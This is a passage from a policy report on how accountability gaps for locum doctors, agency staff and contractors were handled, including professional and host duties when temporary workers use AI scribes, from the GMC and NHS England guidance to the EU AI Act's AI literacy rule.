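The third hospital's medical director and the agency's responsible officer should agree where any investigation takes place. Chapman and Cohen expect the hospital to investigate in some cases, but put the responsible officer in overall charge. The hospital can also refer the case directly to the GMC, which may send it back to the responsible officer. If the case reaches a tribunal, a locum who has relied on the hospital's indemnity alone will have to pay for a lawyer or appear without one.

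Nobody has a stated duty to tell the first two hospitals, although they may hold letters she drafted with the same kind of tool. The agency's officer would have to think to ask them.

Only the responsible officer's referral to the GMC rests on the regulations. The hospital's earlier report to the agency rests on guidance. If the hospital cancels her remaining shifts without reporting to the agency, the officer may have nothing to refer. If a second agency arranged the third placement, the hospital should tell both that agency and her responsible officer, so it has to find out who the officer is. Chapman and Cohen ask a new agency to write to the existing officer when a doctor joins, so that the two can share what they know.

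### Pearson's review and the 2018 guidance

The weak link was already visible at a meeting that NHS England (2014) recorded, where hospitals' responsible officers heard that agencies relied on feedback forms to spot patterns of concern. According to the record, the requests could be numerous, and a hospital might struggle to judge a locum who had stayed only briefly. NHS representatives also said that they referred problems with locums to the GMC immediately, and some believed the GMC had advised this. Immediate referral gets a serious case to the regulator, but it bypasses the person whose job is to spot patterns in less serious ones.

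The GMC commissioned Sir Keith Pearson's review of revalidation, which came out in January 2017. National Health Executive's *Revalidation 'settling well' but GMC urged to cut burden on doctors* (2017) reports that he concluded overall that revalidation had brought significant benefits and needed no "major overhaul". Pearson chaired the GMC's advisory board on revalidation, so he was not a complete outsider.

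He was harsher about locums. Health Business, a trade magazine, reports his finding that hospitals were "unwilling to provide frank feedback" on them. Hospitals that did not want a locum back often did not fully explain why to the agency. Locums were also missing regular appraisals, which made it harder to assess them. The lack of frank feedback also weakens the appraisals that do take place, because appraisers need hospitals' candid opinions to judge a locum's work.

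NHS England responded with Chapman and Cohen's guide, published in October 2018. The guide grew out of working principles that doctors, agencies and healthcare providers had been discussing since 2016, and it divides responsibilities among the three. The doctor collects evidence and declares restrictions. The agency monitors the doctor's practice, arranges appraisals and coordinates the response to concerns. The healthcare provider gives an induction, completes a report at the end of the placement, and passes on anything significant.

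Chapman and Cohen called the rate at which hosts returned exit forms "extremely low", and warned that a doctor with problems would keep moving around if hosts just ended contracts and said nothing. They want a host that ends a placement early to explain why to the doctor and the responsible officer, and they want the officer to chase the host if no explanation arrives.

The guide offered a form short enough to paste into an email. The sender either ticks that there is nothing to report or describes "information of note". Nothing on the form prompts the sender to mention software, so they would report an AI scribe's part in an error only if they thought it worth adding. Some places had gone further and built the exit form into the locum's timesheet, which ties the report to payment. That looks like the most promising idea in the guide, because someone will always have a reason to get the form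 completed.

The guide has little force of its own. Inspectors may take it into account when they judge a hospital, and an agency or colleague can complain to NHS England or the GMC's local adviser about an organisation that withholds information. Agencies also had worse access to official warnings. In 2018, NHS organisations could search online for alert notices about risky professionals, while locum agencies had to ask by email.

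After Pearson's review, the Department of Health also promised to review the responsible officer regulations, partly to make sure that only organisations with robust governance could oversee a doctor's revalidation (General Medical Council, *New action plan to improve revalidation published*).

### What hosts did with the guidance

One research team surveyed NHS trusts and general practices between June and December 2021, about three years after the guide appeared, and published both sets of results in 2023. *The use of locum doctors in the NHS* reports answers from 98 of 191 trusts. *Locum doctors in English general practices* (Stringer, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 605 practices, 16.2% of those that received the survey.

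Just over half of the trusts said they were very or somewhat familiar with the guidance, although the abstract describes trusts as "broadly unfamiliar" with it. Most practices did not know the guidance. The next table shows the share that said they always took each step.

| What the host always does | NHS trusts | General practices |
|---|---|---|
| Checks registration, identity and other documents | 90.3% | 94.7% |
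| Provides an induction, with access to buildings and computers | 69.9% | 81.3% |
| Reports serious incidents to the locum and to the agency or responsible officer | 85.0% | 70.8% |
| Reports complaints in the same way | 74.2% | 68.9% |
| Helps the locum take part in revalidation | 37.6% | 21.8% |
| Helps the locum prepare for appraisal | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Gives the locum feedback from colleagues at the end | 6.5% | 9.4% |
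| Completes an exit report | 6.5% | 5.7% |

Including hosts that give feedback "often" as well as "always" raises the figures to about a fifth of trusts and a quarter of practices. That is still low, given that the whole design depends on feedback. Nearly 60% of practices rarely or never complete an exit report. NHS England organises appraisals for GPs, so practices have an excuse for not doing those, but not for failing to give feedback.

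The general practice figures probably make the sector look better than it is. Stringer and colleagues found that the practices that replied were larger, used fewer locums, served less deprived areas and had better inspection ratings than the rest. The trusts that replied resembled the others in size, ratings and use of locums.

The most encouraging result in either survey, if it reflects what happens, is that 85% of trusts said they always report serious incidents. It seems to conflict with the HSSIB investigators' finding that hospitals often left temporary workers out of inquiries into incidents. Both could be true, since a hospital can inform a locum of an incident without asking for the locum's account. But the investigators' finding deserves more weight on this point, because they read the files, while the survey records what medical directors and staffing managers say their trusts do.

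Neither survey can prove that the guidance failed, because there was no comparable survey before 2018 and hospitals were short of staff and time in 2021. The nearest thing to a baseline is Chapman and Cohen's remark about exit forms, which hosts still seldom filled in three years later. One trust described its situation as "the Wild West", and a practice that had not read the guidance said it was too busy with more critical paperwork.

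Incentives probably explain the pattern better than ignorance does. Checking documents protects the hospital that does it, and a clerk can do it before the shift starts. Feedback takes a senior doctor's time after the locum has gone, and it mostly benefits the next hospital. Better publicity for the guidance would not change those incentives.

### English tests and European alerts

The Ubani case had exposed two weaknesses in how England admitted doctors from Europe. The GMC could not test their English, and a GP who had been turned down for one local list could still join another.

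The 2013 amendment dealt with both, one perhaps incidentally. Since April 2013, a responsible officer in England has had to ensure that doctors entering into contracts with the designated body know enough English to do the work safely. For an agency locum, the duty falls on the agency's responsible officer. The amendment also reflected a wider reorganisation of the NHS, in which a single national body took over the separate local lists of approved GPs, so a GP who fails in one county can no longer try the next.

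In 2014 Parliament let the GMC demand evidence from European doctors before licensing them if it doubted that their English was good enough. Poor English also became a ground for finding a doctor's fitness to practise impaired, so the GMC could act against doctors already working in the UK, including those whose agencies had checked their English carelessly.

The European Union added an alert system in January 2016. A regulator that bans a doctor or restricts their practice has to notify the other member states within three days, through a shared computer network. This would not have stopped Ubani in 2008, because Leeds's doubts about his English were not a ban or restriction. The German authorities would later have learned from an alert that the GMC had struck him off, but this would not have ended his career, because each country decides for itself how to respond.

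The UK lost access to the network when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, and the trade agreement with the EU did not replace it. The GMC now relies on certificates of good standing, which doctors applying for registration must obtain from regulators in other countries where they have recently worked. The loss of the network matters for locums who work in two countries at once, because a certificate covers a doctor's record only up to the application. If a European regulator bans the doctor a year later, the GMC has to hear of it from that regulator, an employer, the press or the doctor, who must report it under the GMC's professional standards.

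### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Ministers amended the responsible officer regulations again with *The Medical Profession (Responsible Officers) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, in force since 27 March 2025. They used only their power under the Medical Act to designate organisations and require them to appoint responsible officers. The extra duties of officers in England, including the English check, come from powers in a different Act, so the amendment probably did not change them.

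A larger change may follow. In March 2026, the government began consulting on a draft order to rewrite the law under which the GMC regulates doctors (*PSA welcomes consultation on changes to healthcare regulation*, 2026). The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, supports the plan to give them more autonomy. According to the Royal College of Podiatry's response, the GMC would no longer need the Privy Council's approval for new rules. The GMC could then change its procedures faster, but that alone would not make a hospital give an agency an honest account of a locum's work.

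The NHS's move from agency to bank staff, which sped up in 2025/26, may matter more in practice. When a trust's bank employs a doctor who works mainly there, the doctor's responsible officer is usually the trust's medical director, who can ask about the doctor's work on the ward in person. That removes the gap between host and agency which Pearson criticised. The move helps less when a doctor takes bank shifts at four trusts, because the trust where the doctor does most clinical work provides the responsible officer, and the other three still have to decide to write to that officer. Chapman and Cohen also noted that working through a regional bank, which places doctors at several hospitals, does not necessarily connect a doctor to any trust.

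## How were gaps closed for other agency workers and contractors?

Doctors keep the same registration when they change posts, and the British reforms, including revalidation, all depend on it. Most other temporary workers have no comparable registration. Lawmakers have tried to close this gap in four ways: registering individual workers, regulating the terms on which host organisations hire them, giving courts power over contractors abroad, and letting employers judge people who have already left. None of these measures was designed with AI in mind, and the evidence on how well they worked is uneven.

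### The technician who kept moving

David Kwiatkowski worked as a radiographer in American hospitals, mostly in rooms where doctors treat the heart and blood vessels through thin tubes. Patients there often receive fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. He stole syringes of it, injected himself, refilled the used syringes with saline and put them back for other patients. He had hepatitis C and had known it since at least June 2010. *Former Employee Of Exeter Hospital Sentenced In Connection With Widespread Hepatitis C* (2013), a notice from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, reports 45 infected patients and links the virus to one death. A judge sentenced him to 39 years in prison.

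Hospitals had suspected him of stealing drugs several times before the outbreak. The Maryland Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Public Health Vulnerability Review* (2013) reconstructs his career, partly from subpoenaed records. In 2006 he resigned from a Michigan hospital that had suspended him on this suspicion, and the next year he began travelling for staffing agencies. In May 2008 a Pittsburgh hospital ended his placement after a colleague allegedly saw him hide a fentanyl syringe in his clothes. His agency, Maxim, ran its own drug tests, which reportedly came back negative. Maxim judged the allegation unsubstantiated and recorded that he could work for it again. A month later another agency placed him in Baltimore.

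In spring 2010 a colleague at an Arizona hospital found him unresponsive beside a toilet that contained a syringe labelled fentanyl. This time the agency, SpringBoard, reported him to the state licensing board and to the national body that certifies radiographers. Arizona began investigating at once and he surrendered his licence there, but the national body took no action. When a recruiter at a third agency, Medical Solutions, learned that SpringBoard would not rehire him, she emailed her superior to ask whether to go ahead and got approval 35 minutes later. Medical Solutions placed him at a Kansas hospital, where he infected six patients. The Maryland Department of Health and Mental Hygiene found no sign that the agency had warned the hospital.

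Licensing did not stop Kwiatkowski either. Maryland's licensing board asked applicants whether any healthcare employer had disciplined or dismissed them, but its staff contacted only the employers an applicant named when answering yes. Kwiatkowski answered no twice, so the staff contacted none. The national data bank that tells American hospitals about restrictions on doctors could not accept hospitals' reports about radiographers. Agencies also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because hospitals paid them only for successful placements. Only Florida regulated agencies that placed workers like him.

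An agency brought Kwiatkowski to Exeter Hospital in New Hampshire in April 2011, and the hospital then hired him permanently. Most of the known infections, 32 of them, occurred there. Hiring him permanently gave the hospital more chances to notice the problem, but it wasted them. State investigators found that Exeter had ignored its own employees' concerns about him and had told at least one person not to file a report, according to the Press Herald. Fierce Healthcare's *Hep C 'serial infector' sentenced to 39 years in prison* reports that Exeter also sued Kwiatkowski and the agencies that had placed him.

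### What a register did in New Hampshire

New Hampshire responded in 2014 by creating a register for medical technicians. The public radio station NHPR reported that the state's hospital association, attorney general and health department backed the bill, while opponents argued that it could harm job creation. The law covers health workers without another state licence who have access to both patients and controlled drugs. Under the current text, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Board of Registration of Medical Technicians*, applicants must submit fingerprints, a ten-year work history and details of any complaints to licensing bodies, and registration lasts two years.

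The strongest provision requires a hospital or clinic to tell the board within 30 days when a registered technician resigns voluntarily to settle allegations of misconduct. Michigan had no such rule when Kwiatkowski resigned under suspicion in 2006. The hospital or clinic must also tell the board within 30 days if it disciplines a registered technician over controlled drugs, incompetence or disruptive conduct, or takes action that ends the person's employment.

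The law might not have stopped him at the state border. The fingerprint check would probably have revealed a drink-driving conviction he had hidden, but none of the earlier drug incidents had led to a criminal record. Hospitals in other states don't have to report to the New Hampshire board, and the law doesn't expressly require the board to call anyone in the ten-year work history. The law also requires health facilities, but not staffing agencies, to report. Part of that duty refers to an "employment relationship", so a hospital that lets an agency contract lapse might conclude that it has nothing to report. The register may be more useful to the next state a bad technician moves to, if that state asks the board.

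Local 10 (2022) reported that no other state had followed New Hampshire's example. By 2022 the board had not met for over a year because it could not assemble enough members. The director of the licensing office told legislators she was greatly concerned that the state was failing in its obligation to protect the public. The lower house voted that spring to abolish registration. One supporter of the bill argued that a single bad actor did not justify making thousands of technicians register and pay fees. The Senate killed the bill, New Hampshire General Court's *HB1330* (2022), in April. A second attempt, which would have kept the register but abolished the board, stalled two years later.

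The New Hampshire Office of Professional Licensure and Certification's *11th Annual Report* (2025) lists one member for the Board of Registration of Medical Technicians, which should have five, and no meetings in the year to June 2025. The register then held 1,588 technicians, and the office recorded two complaints about them. That is roughly 1.3 complaints per thousand registrations, compared with 4.4 across all the professions the office oversees. The rate might be low because technicians behave well or because few people report them. The board's public list of disciplinary orders, *Board of Registration for Medical Technicians Board Actions*, contains five, all from 2020 and January 2021.

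A shortage of staff is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The register cost just under $100,000 to run that year, and fees covered about nine-tenths of it. When a new head of enforcement took over the licensing office's complaints in late 2024, the system listed 6,000 as possibly pending. After staff cleared out cases that were closed or too old, 2,500 remained, and nobody had begun an initial investigation into 1,500 of them.

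Supporters of the register believe it has deterred people like Kwiatkowski. A medical officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, told Local 10 that the agency knew of no recent outbreaks caused by staff stealing drugs. But his statement covered the whole country, including the 49 states without this register, and he credited tighter control of drugs and better communication between states.

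### Rules about hiring rather than about the worker

Britain had put some of the missing duties on agencies years earlier. The Conduct of Employment Agencies and Employment Businesses Regulations 2003 (the Conduct Regulations) require an agency to confirm a worker's identity and check that the worker has the experience, training and qualifications the host considers necessary. If the job requires a professional qualification or involves vulnerable people, the agency must also obtain copies of the worker's qualifications and two references from people unrelated to the worker. An agency that cannot get everything may still supply the worker, but must tell the host what is missing.

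The duty continues after the worker starts. If an agency learns something that suggests a worker may be unsuitable, it must tell the current host the same day, or the next business day if that isn't practicable, and make further enquiries. If the information gives it reasonable grounds to believe the worker is unsuitable, it must also end the supply. Under this rule, Medical Solutions would have struggled to justify its silence towards the Kansas hospital. Breaching the regulations is a criminal offence, and anyone who suffers loss as a result can sue.

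These duties mainly protect the current host. An agency that drops a worker need not warn the next agency or earlier hosts, who may want to recheck the worker's files. Agencies generally have to keep their records for only a year after they last served the worker. Contractors who work through their own companies can opt out of the regulations unless the work involves vulnerable people.

England added stricter rules for one profession, social work, in 2024, though there had been no single disaster like the outbreak at Exeter. Social workers were leaving council jobs in children's services for better-paid agency work, sometimes early in their careers, and each time one left, children lost a social worker they knew. Agencies had also begun to supply whole teams with their own managers. The Department for Education's *Child and Family Social Workers* (2024), which introduced the consultation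 on the rules, refers to a 2022 independent review that recommended relying less on agencies, both to give families more stable relationships and to save money.

The rules took effect on 31 October 2024 and bind the council, which is the host. Four of them bear on accountability:

- A council should take on an agency social worker only if the person has at least three years' experience since qualifying as a direct employee in council children's services.
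- It should obtain detailed references about the worker's practice before the person starts, and write one on a standard form for each agency social worker it has used.
- It should not hire someone through an agency within three months of that person leaving a permanent council job in the same region.
- If it hires a project team, it should keep control of the team's practice, and the rules apply to each member individually.

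Regional pay caps accompany these rules. The Department for Education's *Child and family social workers* explains that councils are legally required to submit data and should follow the other rules unless exceptional circumstances arise. The reference form follows the professional standards of Social Work England, which registers social workers.

The rule on references is better designed than the exit forms for locum doctors, which hospitals were supposed to send but rarely did, and which nobody was waiting for. The next council needs the reference before it can hire, so the worker, the agency and the council all have a reason to chase it. The rule on project teams addresses the problem of many hands, because a council that hires a packaged team must still know who its members are and supervise their work.

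Use of agency social workers has fallen, but the drop began too early for the rules to explain all of it. Community Care's *Number of agency social workers falls for first time in seven years* reports the equivalent of 6,521 full-time agency workers on 30 September 2024, down 9.2% in a year. The rules started a month after that count, though councils and workers may have adjusted in advance because ministers had published their plans in October 2023. The Professional Social Work Magazine's *Vacancies down 17% (but still one in seven posts not permanently filled)* reports a further drop by September 2025. The Department for Education's *Children's social work workforce* reports that about 300 social workers left council jobs for agency work that year, 53% fewer than the year before, but that number had already been falling for two years.

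All these figures measure how many agency workers councils use, not whether referees write candidly or whether a council has ever rejected someone because of a reference. The pay caps and the three-month wait could explain the whole decline even if every reference were bland.

### Contractors outside the courts' reach

In 2000 an American appeals court overturned the conviction of a civilian who had sexually abused his stepdaughter in military housing in Germany, because the federal law prosecutors had used did not apply on the base. Supreme Court rulings had long prevented the military from trying civilians in peacetime. Germany could have prosecuted him, but host countries often did not prosecute such cases. The court took the unusual step of sending its opinion to the relevant committees of Congress.

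Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act that November. It lets federal prosecutors charge civilians who commit serious crimes while employed by, or accompanying, the American armed forces abroad. A serious crime is one that would carry more than a year in prison if committed on federal territory. The act covers civilian contractors and their employees, but not citizens of the host country or people who normally live there. Someone who held a covered position at the time of the crime can still be charged after leaving the job.

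The first version of the Act covered Defense Department contractors but not those of other departments. This gap mattered at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American personnel abused detainees in 2003 and 2004, because some of the interrogators worked for CACI, a Virginia company whose contract ran through the Department of the Interior. An Army investigation found no credible oversight of how the company performed that contract at the prison. Courts martial convicted eleven soldiers, but no contractor faced criminal charges. In October 2004, Congress extended the Act to other departments' contractors, as long as their work supported the Defense Department's mission.

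That condition was disputed in the best-known prosecution. In 2007 guards from Blackwater, a security company working for the State Department, shot into traffic in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed at least 14 civilians. Their lawyers argued that protecting diplomats did not support the military's mission. The courts disagreed, and juries eventually convicted four guards, one of them of murder. The Act had given a court power over the contractors, but President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

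The Abu Ghraib detainees had to use the civil courts. In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, which began in 2008, they relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. They argued that the company's interrogators had conspired with soldiers to "soften up" detainees for questioning, so they did not have to prove that a particular CACI employee had struck them. Judges dismissed the case in 2013 and 2015, but appeal courts revived it both times.

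CACI's main defence at trial was that its interrogators were "borrowed servants", meaning that the Army directed their daily work and should therefore be held responsible for it. If that defence had succeeded, the detainees could have claimed only against the Army, which is largely immune from such claims. The first jury could not agree on a verdict in May 2024. A second jury found CACI liable that November and awarded three men $14 million each, made up of $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. CACI appealed, and the federal appeals court that covers Virginia heard argument in September 2025.

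The verdict came about twenty years after the abuse. It was against a large company that could afford to fight the case for sixteen of those years. A lone freelancer would have run out of money much sooner, as would most claimants without free legal help. An earlier group of detainees, who sued in Washington, lost in 2009 when a different appeals court held that federal military interests barred their claims.

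### Senior officials who had already left

Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but did not use AI in today's sense. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare department took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while out of work, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The department then demanded repayment of benefits for the months without work, unless the person could prove they had earned nothing then. In 2021, a judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

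A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. By then the two officials who had led the responsible department had left it. The Public Service Act already allowed agencies to decide whether a former employee had broken the public service's code of conduct. It was less clear whether anyone could decide this about a former agency head, who is appointed separately. The royal commission recommended amending the Act to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former heads, and Parliament has since done so.

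The commissioner's inquiry into 16 people ended in September 2024 and found that 12 of them had breached the code a total of 97 times. The commissioner named the two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell, who had 12 breaches, and Renée Leon, who had 13. Those still in the public service could face a reprimand, a fine or demotion, but the former department heads could not, because every sanction in the Act depends on the person still having a public service job.

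A published finding is still useful because it settles whether a person left with a clean record, and later employers can read it. But the commissioner withheld the names of the other former staff, so the findings about them are much less useful to employers. The public service's code also doesn't bind outsiders such as consultants, so they can't be found in breach of it. PwC, a consultancy, received about A$850,000 for a review of Robodebt but never delivered the final report. It later repaid the fee.

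### What each remedy needs and what it misses

| Remedy | What it needs in order to work | Time limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the person | A register with active staff, employers who report, and other states that check it | Employers have 30 days to report | Work that needs no registration, and incidents in places with no duty to report |
| Regulate the engagement | A duty to share information, and hosts that refuse workers without references | References come before the work; agencies may discard records after a year | Errors that surface after the reference |
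| Extend jurisdiction to the contractor | A court with power, and a prosecutor or a well-funded claimant | Five years for most federal crimes | Careless work that falls short of a serious wrong |
| Keep jurisdiction after departure | A law that covers former staff, and records of what they did | Robodebt findings came five to nine years after the conduct | Outside contractors, and any real penalty |

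A register and a reference duty help the next host, while the other two remedies help establish what happened at the last one, so neither pair can replace the other. Kwiatkowski needed to be stopped before his next placement, which a court judgment years later could not have done. The Robodebt officials had already finished the conduct in question, and hiring checks by their next employers could not help the people who had received false debts.

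The case of the Victorian child protection worker shows how narrow each remedy is. No register or prosecutor was available in that case. Under a reference duty like England's, the next employer could have learned of the episode, but only if the department had finished its inquiry first. A power to make findings after a worker leaves would have let the department reach a formal conclusion, but not obtain the worker's prompts.

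### Careers and untested allegations

The two quick remedies are quick because they take effect before anyone has proved the accusation. Maxim's file on Kwiatkowski in 2008 contained an accusation, a dismissal, a denial and a negative drug test. An innocent technician with a hostile colleague could have had the same file. If agencies had passed every such file to every host, they would have exposed Kwiatkowski two years earlier, but they would also have ended some careers over incidents that never happened. Temporary workers are especially vulnerable because a new host can pick someone else.

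In New Hampshire, an employer must report a technician's resignation even if it has established nothing, but the board can discipline the technician only after a hearing. Britain does something similar for work with children and vulnerable adults. If an employer or agency removes someone over a risk of harm, or would have done so had the person not left, it must refer them to the Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps lists of people banned from such work. In most cases the person can argue their case before the service decides on a ban, and can then appeal to a tribunal.

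References are harder to protect in this way because there is no hearing. The rules differ in whom they protect when a report or reference is wrong. New Hampshire shields anyone who reports to the board in good faith from being sued, which encourages reports but leaves a wrongly accused technician with little recourse against the person who reported them. Under a 1994 House of Lords decision, an employer in England owes a former employee a duty of care when writing a reference and may have to pay damages for a careless one. That protects the worker, but it also explains why many employers confirm only job titles and dates. Legal protection may not be enough to change this habit. Maryland already protected employers who gave honest references, but the Maryland Department of Health and Mental Hygiene found that they were still reluctant to give them, either because they did not know the law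 or wanted more protection.

A 2011 Court of Appeal case about a social worker offers a workable compromise. After Mr Jackson left Liverpool City Council, colleagues found possible problems with his record-keeping. When another council asked for a reference, Liverpool mentioned the concerns but explained that it had not investigated them and could not say whether they were justified. Jackson did not get the job, but the court held that the reference was fair because Liverpool had separated what it knew from what it suspected.

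## What must be in place before a temporary worker uses AI?

Some duties apply from the moment a worker opens an AI tool, whereas references, registers and misconduct findings matter only once somebody suspects the worker. In Britain, professional regulators place short, firm duties on the individual. The host organisation's duties are longer but are mostly set out in guidance. The European Union (EU) has placed binding duties on hosts, although in 2026 it weakened one and postponed others. Few of these rules deal with temporary staff directly, so how they apply to a locum or contractor often has to be inferred from general wording.

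### What the individual must do

The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* is the main text for UK doctors. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and the ordinary professional standards still apply. They should discuss the technology with patients, including its uncertainties and the alternatives. They must work within the limits of their competence and report incidents in which software put someone at risk or could have done. A doctor who thinks a tool endangers patients should raise the concern as they would any other safety concern.

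The GMC also expects whoever created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that part of the work, whether they are a developer, an employer or a doctor. This is fair in principle, since a locum who had no say in buying an AI scribe should not answer for how well the hospital tested it. However, because the GMC regulates individuals, it can discipline the locum who signed the note, and perhaps a medical director who approved the tool recklessly, but it has no power over the hospital or the software company.

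The competence rule is harder on locums than on permanent doctors. A doctor who uses one AI scribe every day learns what it tends to get wrong, such as drug names or who said what, but a locum may use three different scribes in a month. On a strict reading, a locum who has never used a hospital's scribe should get some instruction first or write the note without it.

The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacy in Great Britain, registers pharmacies as well as pharmacists. If a locum pharmacist makes an error with an untested AI tool, it can therefore look into both the locum's conduct and the owner's. Under its position statement on AI, as reported by the trade magazine Pharmacy Business, pharmacy professionals remain personally accountable for their decisions, much as doctors do. The regulator also wants pharmacy owners and superintendent pharmacists to carry out due diligence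 on whether a tool is safe and fit for its purpose.

The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) puts more of this work on the doctor, who should be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. A permanent doctor might do this by reading the hospital's assessment, but a locum on a first shift could do little more than ask whether one exists.

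NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check that their organisation has approved a scribe, and to find out what rules apply, before using it. If the organisation has no policy yet, they should speak to the relevant people there. Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, adds that those who rely on a state indemnity scheme may want to clarify their position with the scheme. A locum who knows whom to ask can make these checks in a few minutes.

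### The Professional Standards Authority's workshop

The Professional Standards Authority has looked at whether professionals need more guidance than this. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an online workshop that the authority held with the University of Bristol on 27 February 2026. Seventeen service users, 16 people from regulators, one from a voluntary register and four others discussed five invented cases in small groups and then compared views. Professionals who use AI were absent because a separate government commission was consulting them.

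In one of the cases, a social worker with a heavy caseload uses an AI tool to summarise a meeting with Kai. The summary wrongly records that Kai was having suicidal thoughts. The social worker scans the transcript for a couple of minutes and files the summary, which triggers an urgent and distressing mental health assessment. The group that discussed the case saw nothing new in principle, because professionals have long dictated notes for somebody else to type and have always had to check the result.

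The comparison with dictation, though partly fair, understates the difficulty of checking. A typist may mishear a word but rarely invents a symptom that nobody mentioned. To catch an invention, the social worker has to remember the conversation, which gets harder with each meeting held before the check. The group suggested that professionals could use guidance to tell an employer that they need time to check what the tool produces. That argument might work for a permanent employee, but an agency worker who tries it may not get another shift.

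Attendees broadly agreed on several points:

- Regulators should help professionals apply existing standards to AI and not invent new ethical principles.
- Individual users cannot and should not be responsible for finding a tool's faults before an organisation introduces it.
- Training should continue throughout a career, and some attendees wanted employers to protect time for it.
- People should be able to report errors without automatically facing a sanction, although an individual may still be at fault.

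Some held that the professional using the tool is ultimately responsible for harm, while others put most of the responsibility on the developer or the hospital. Smith and colleagues concede that the discussion produced no clear way to decide, and they doubt that regulators can settle the question before courts or legislators do.

According to Smith and colleagues, a professional is likely to become a moral crumple zone when an employer requires or encourages the use of AI, the professional has little power to challenge it, and the professional keeps all the responsibility. Many locums meet all three conditions on their first day. Smith and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead define what counts as adequate care when a professional uses an AI tool. The professional might have to confirm that the tool is approved for the task, follow the instructions, check that the output looks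 right, and report errors. Each of these implies a duty for the organisation. For example, staff need a working way to report errors, and temporary staff often lack even the log-in to do so.

Smith and colleagues do not mention locums or agency workers. The closest groups they discuss are sole practitioners, who often look to their regulator in place of a manager, and self-employed people who belong to no register and answer only to general business law. The workshop is also modest evidence, because it lasted a single day, had some technical trouble, and produced a report that does not count how many people held each view. Smith and colleagues offer their findings as a starting point, not as recommendations. Still, the people who warned against leaving everything to the frontline were mostly patients and regulators, who had no obvious interest in excusing professionals.

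### What the host must do before it introduces a scribe

The NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is addressed to the managers who buy and install scribes in England. Before clinicians start using one, the host should do the following:

1. Appoint a clinical safety officer and list what could go wrong, such as missing information or a remark recorded in the wrong context.
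2. Complete the national safety standard for organisations that introduce health software, known as DCB0160. This includes a log of hazards and a written case for why the tool is safe enough to use there.
3. Assess the risks to patients' data.
4. Connect the scribe to the patient record system, so that nobody has to copy and paste notes.
5. Train staff, and make sure that users review and approve each output before anyone acts on it.
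6. Monitor accuracy through audits and incident reports, using data collected independently of the supplier.

The supplier has to meet a matching safety standard, DCB0129. In *GP mythbuster 109*, the Care Quality Commission likewise expects general practices to check the developer's compliance and to have a clinical risk assessment.

NHS England also keeps a registry of AI scribe suppliers. It opened in January 2026 with 19 of them, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete. It doesn't endorse any of them. Their products must be registered as at least Class 1 medical devices, the lowest risk class, where manufacturers generally assess their own products. The host still has to decide whether a scribe is safe on its own wards, so a locum who used a registered scribe at one hospital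 can't assume that the next has approved it.

Patients do not have to give explicit consent to the use of an ambient scribe in their own care, but the organisation must be open about using one, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Clinicians, including locums, therefore need to know what to tell patients who ask about it, such as where the recording goes.

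The host must provide training on a scribe if it counts as a medical device and its manufacturer has decided that safe use depends on training. Otherwise, NHS England recommends training that reminds practitioners to review and correct drafts, with retraining when an update changes the product. Care Quality Commission inspectors may look for evidence that the relevant staff have been trained, so hosts have some reason to follow the recommendation.

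NHS England does not explain how to train someone who arrives for a single shift. A hospital that trains everyone in the month it introduces an AI scribe will miss every locum who arrives later, and an annual refresher will miss most of them too. The hospital could withhold access to the scribe until a locum completes a short module, and let them type notes in the meantime. This would protect patients from untrained use, but it would also give locums another system they cannot get into and a reason to use their own tools.

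### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems more strictly the riskier their use, and places many of its duties on the deployer. The text as it has stood since July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI scribe is a deployer. A freelance lawyer who uses a chatbot on a client's case is usually one too, because the definition covers individuals. A staffing agency that only supplies a nurse is not a deployer unless it also provides the tool.

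Article 4 contains the only training duty that applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. It concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and understand the harm it can cause. From February 2025, deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty from 27 July 2026. Deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

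A deployer's measures must still cover both its own staff and other people who operate or use AI on its behalf, which is the requirement that matters most for temporary staff. In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes this to include contractors and service providers. *Article 4*, published by the Spanish AI agency AESIA, includes the European Commission's answers to common questions about the older wording. The Commission gave contractors as an example and said that they generally need the same skills as employees who do the same task. A hospital therefore can't leave an agency nurse out of its training just because the agency employs her.

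The Act requires no particular syllabus, certificate or number of training hours, so a hospital might satisfy it with a short briefing. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that poor AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm follows. It recommends keeping records of what each training measure covered and who took part. Such records would establish whether anybody had shown a locum the tool, even after the locum had left.

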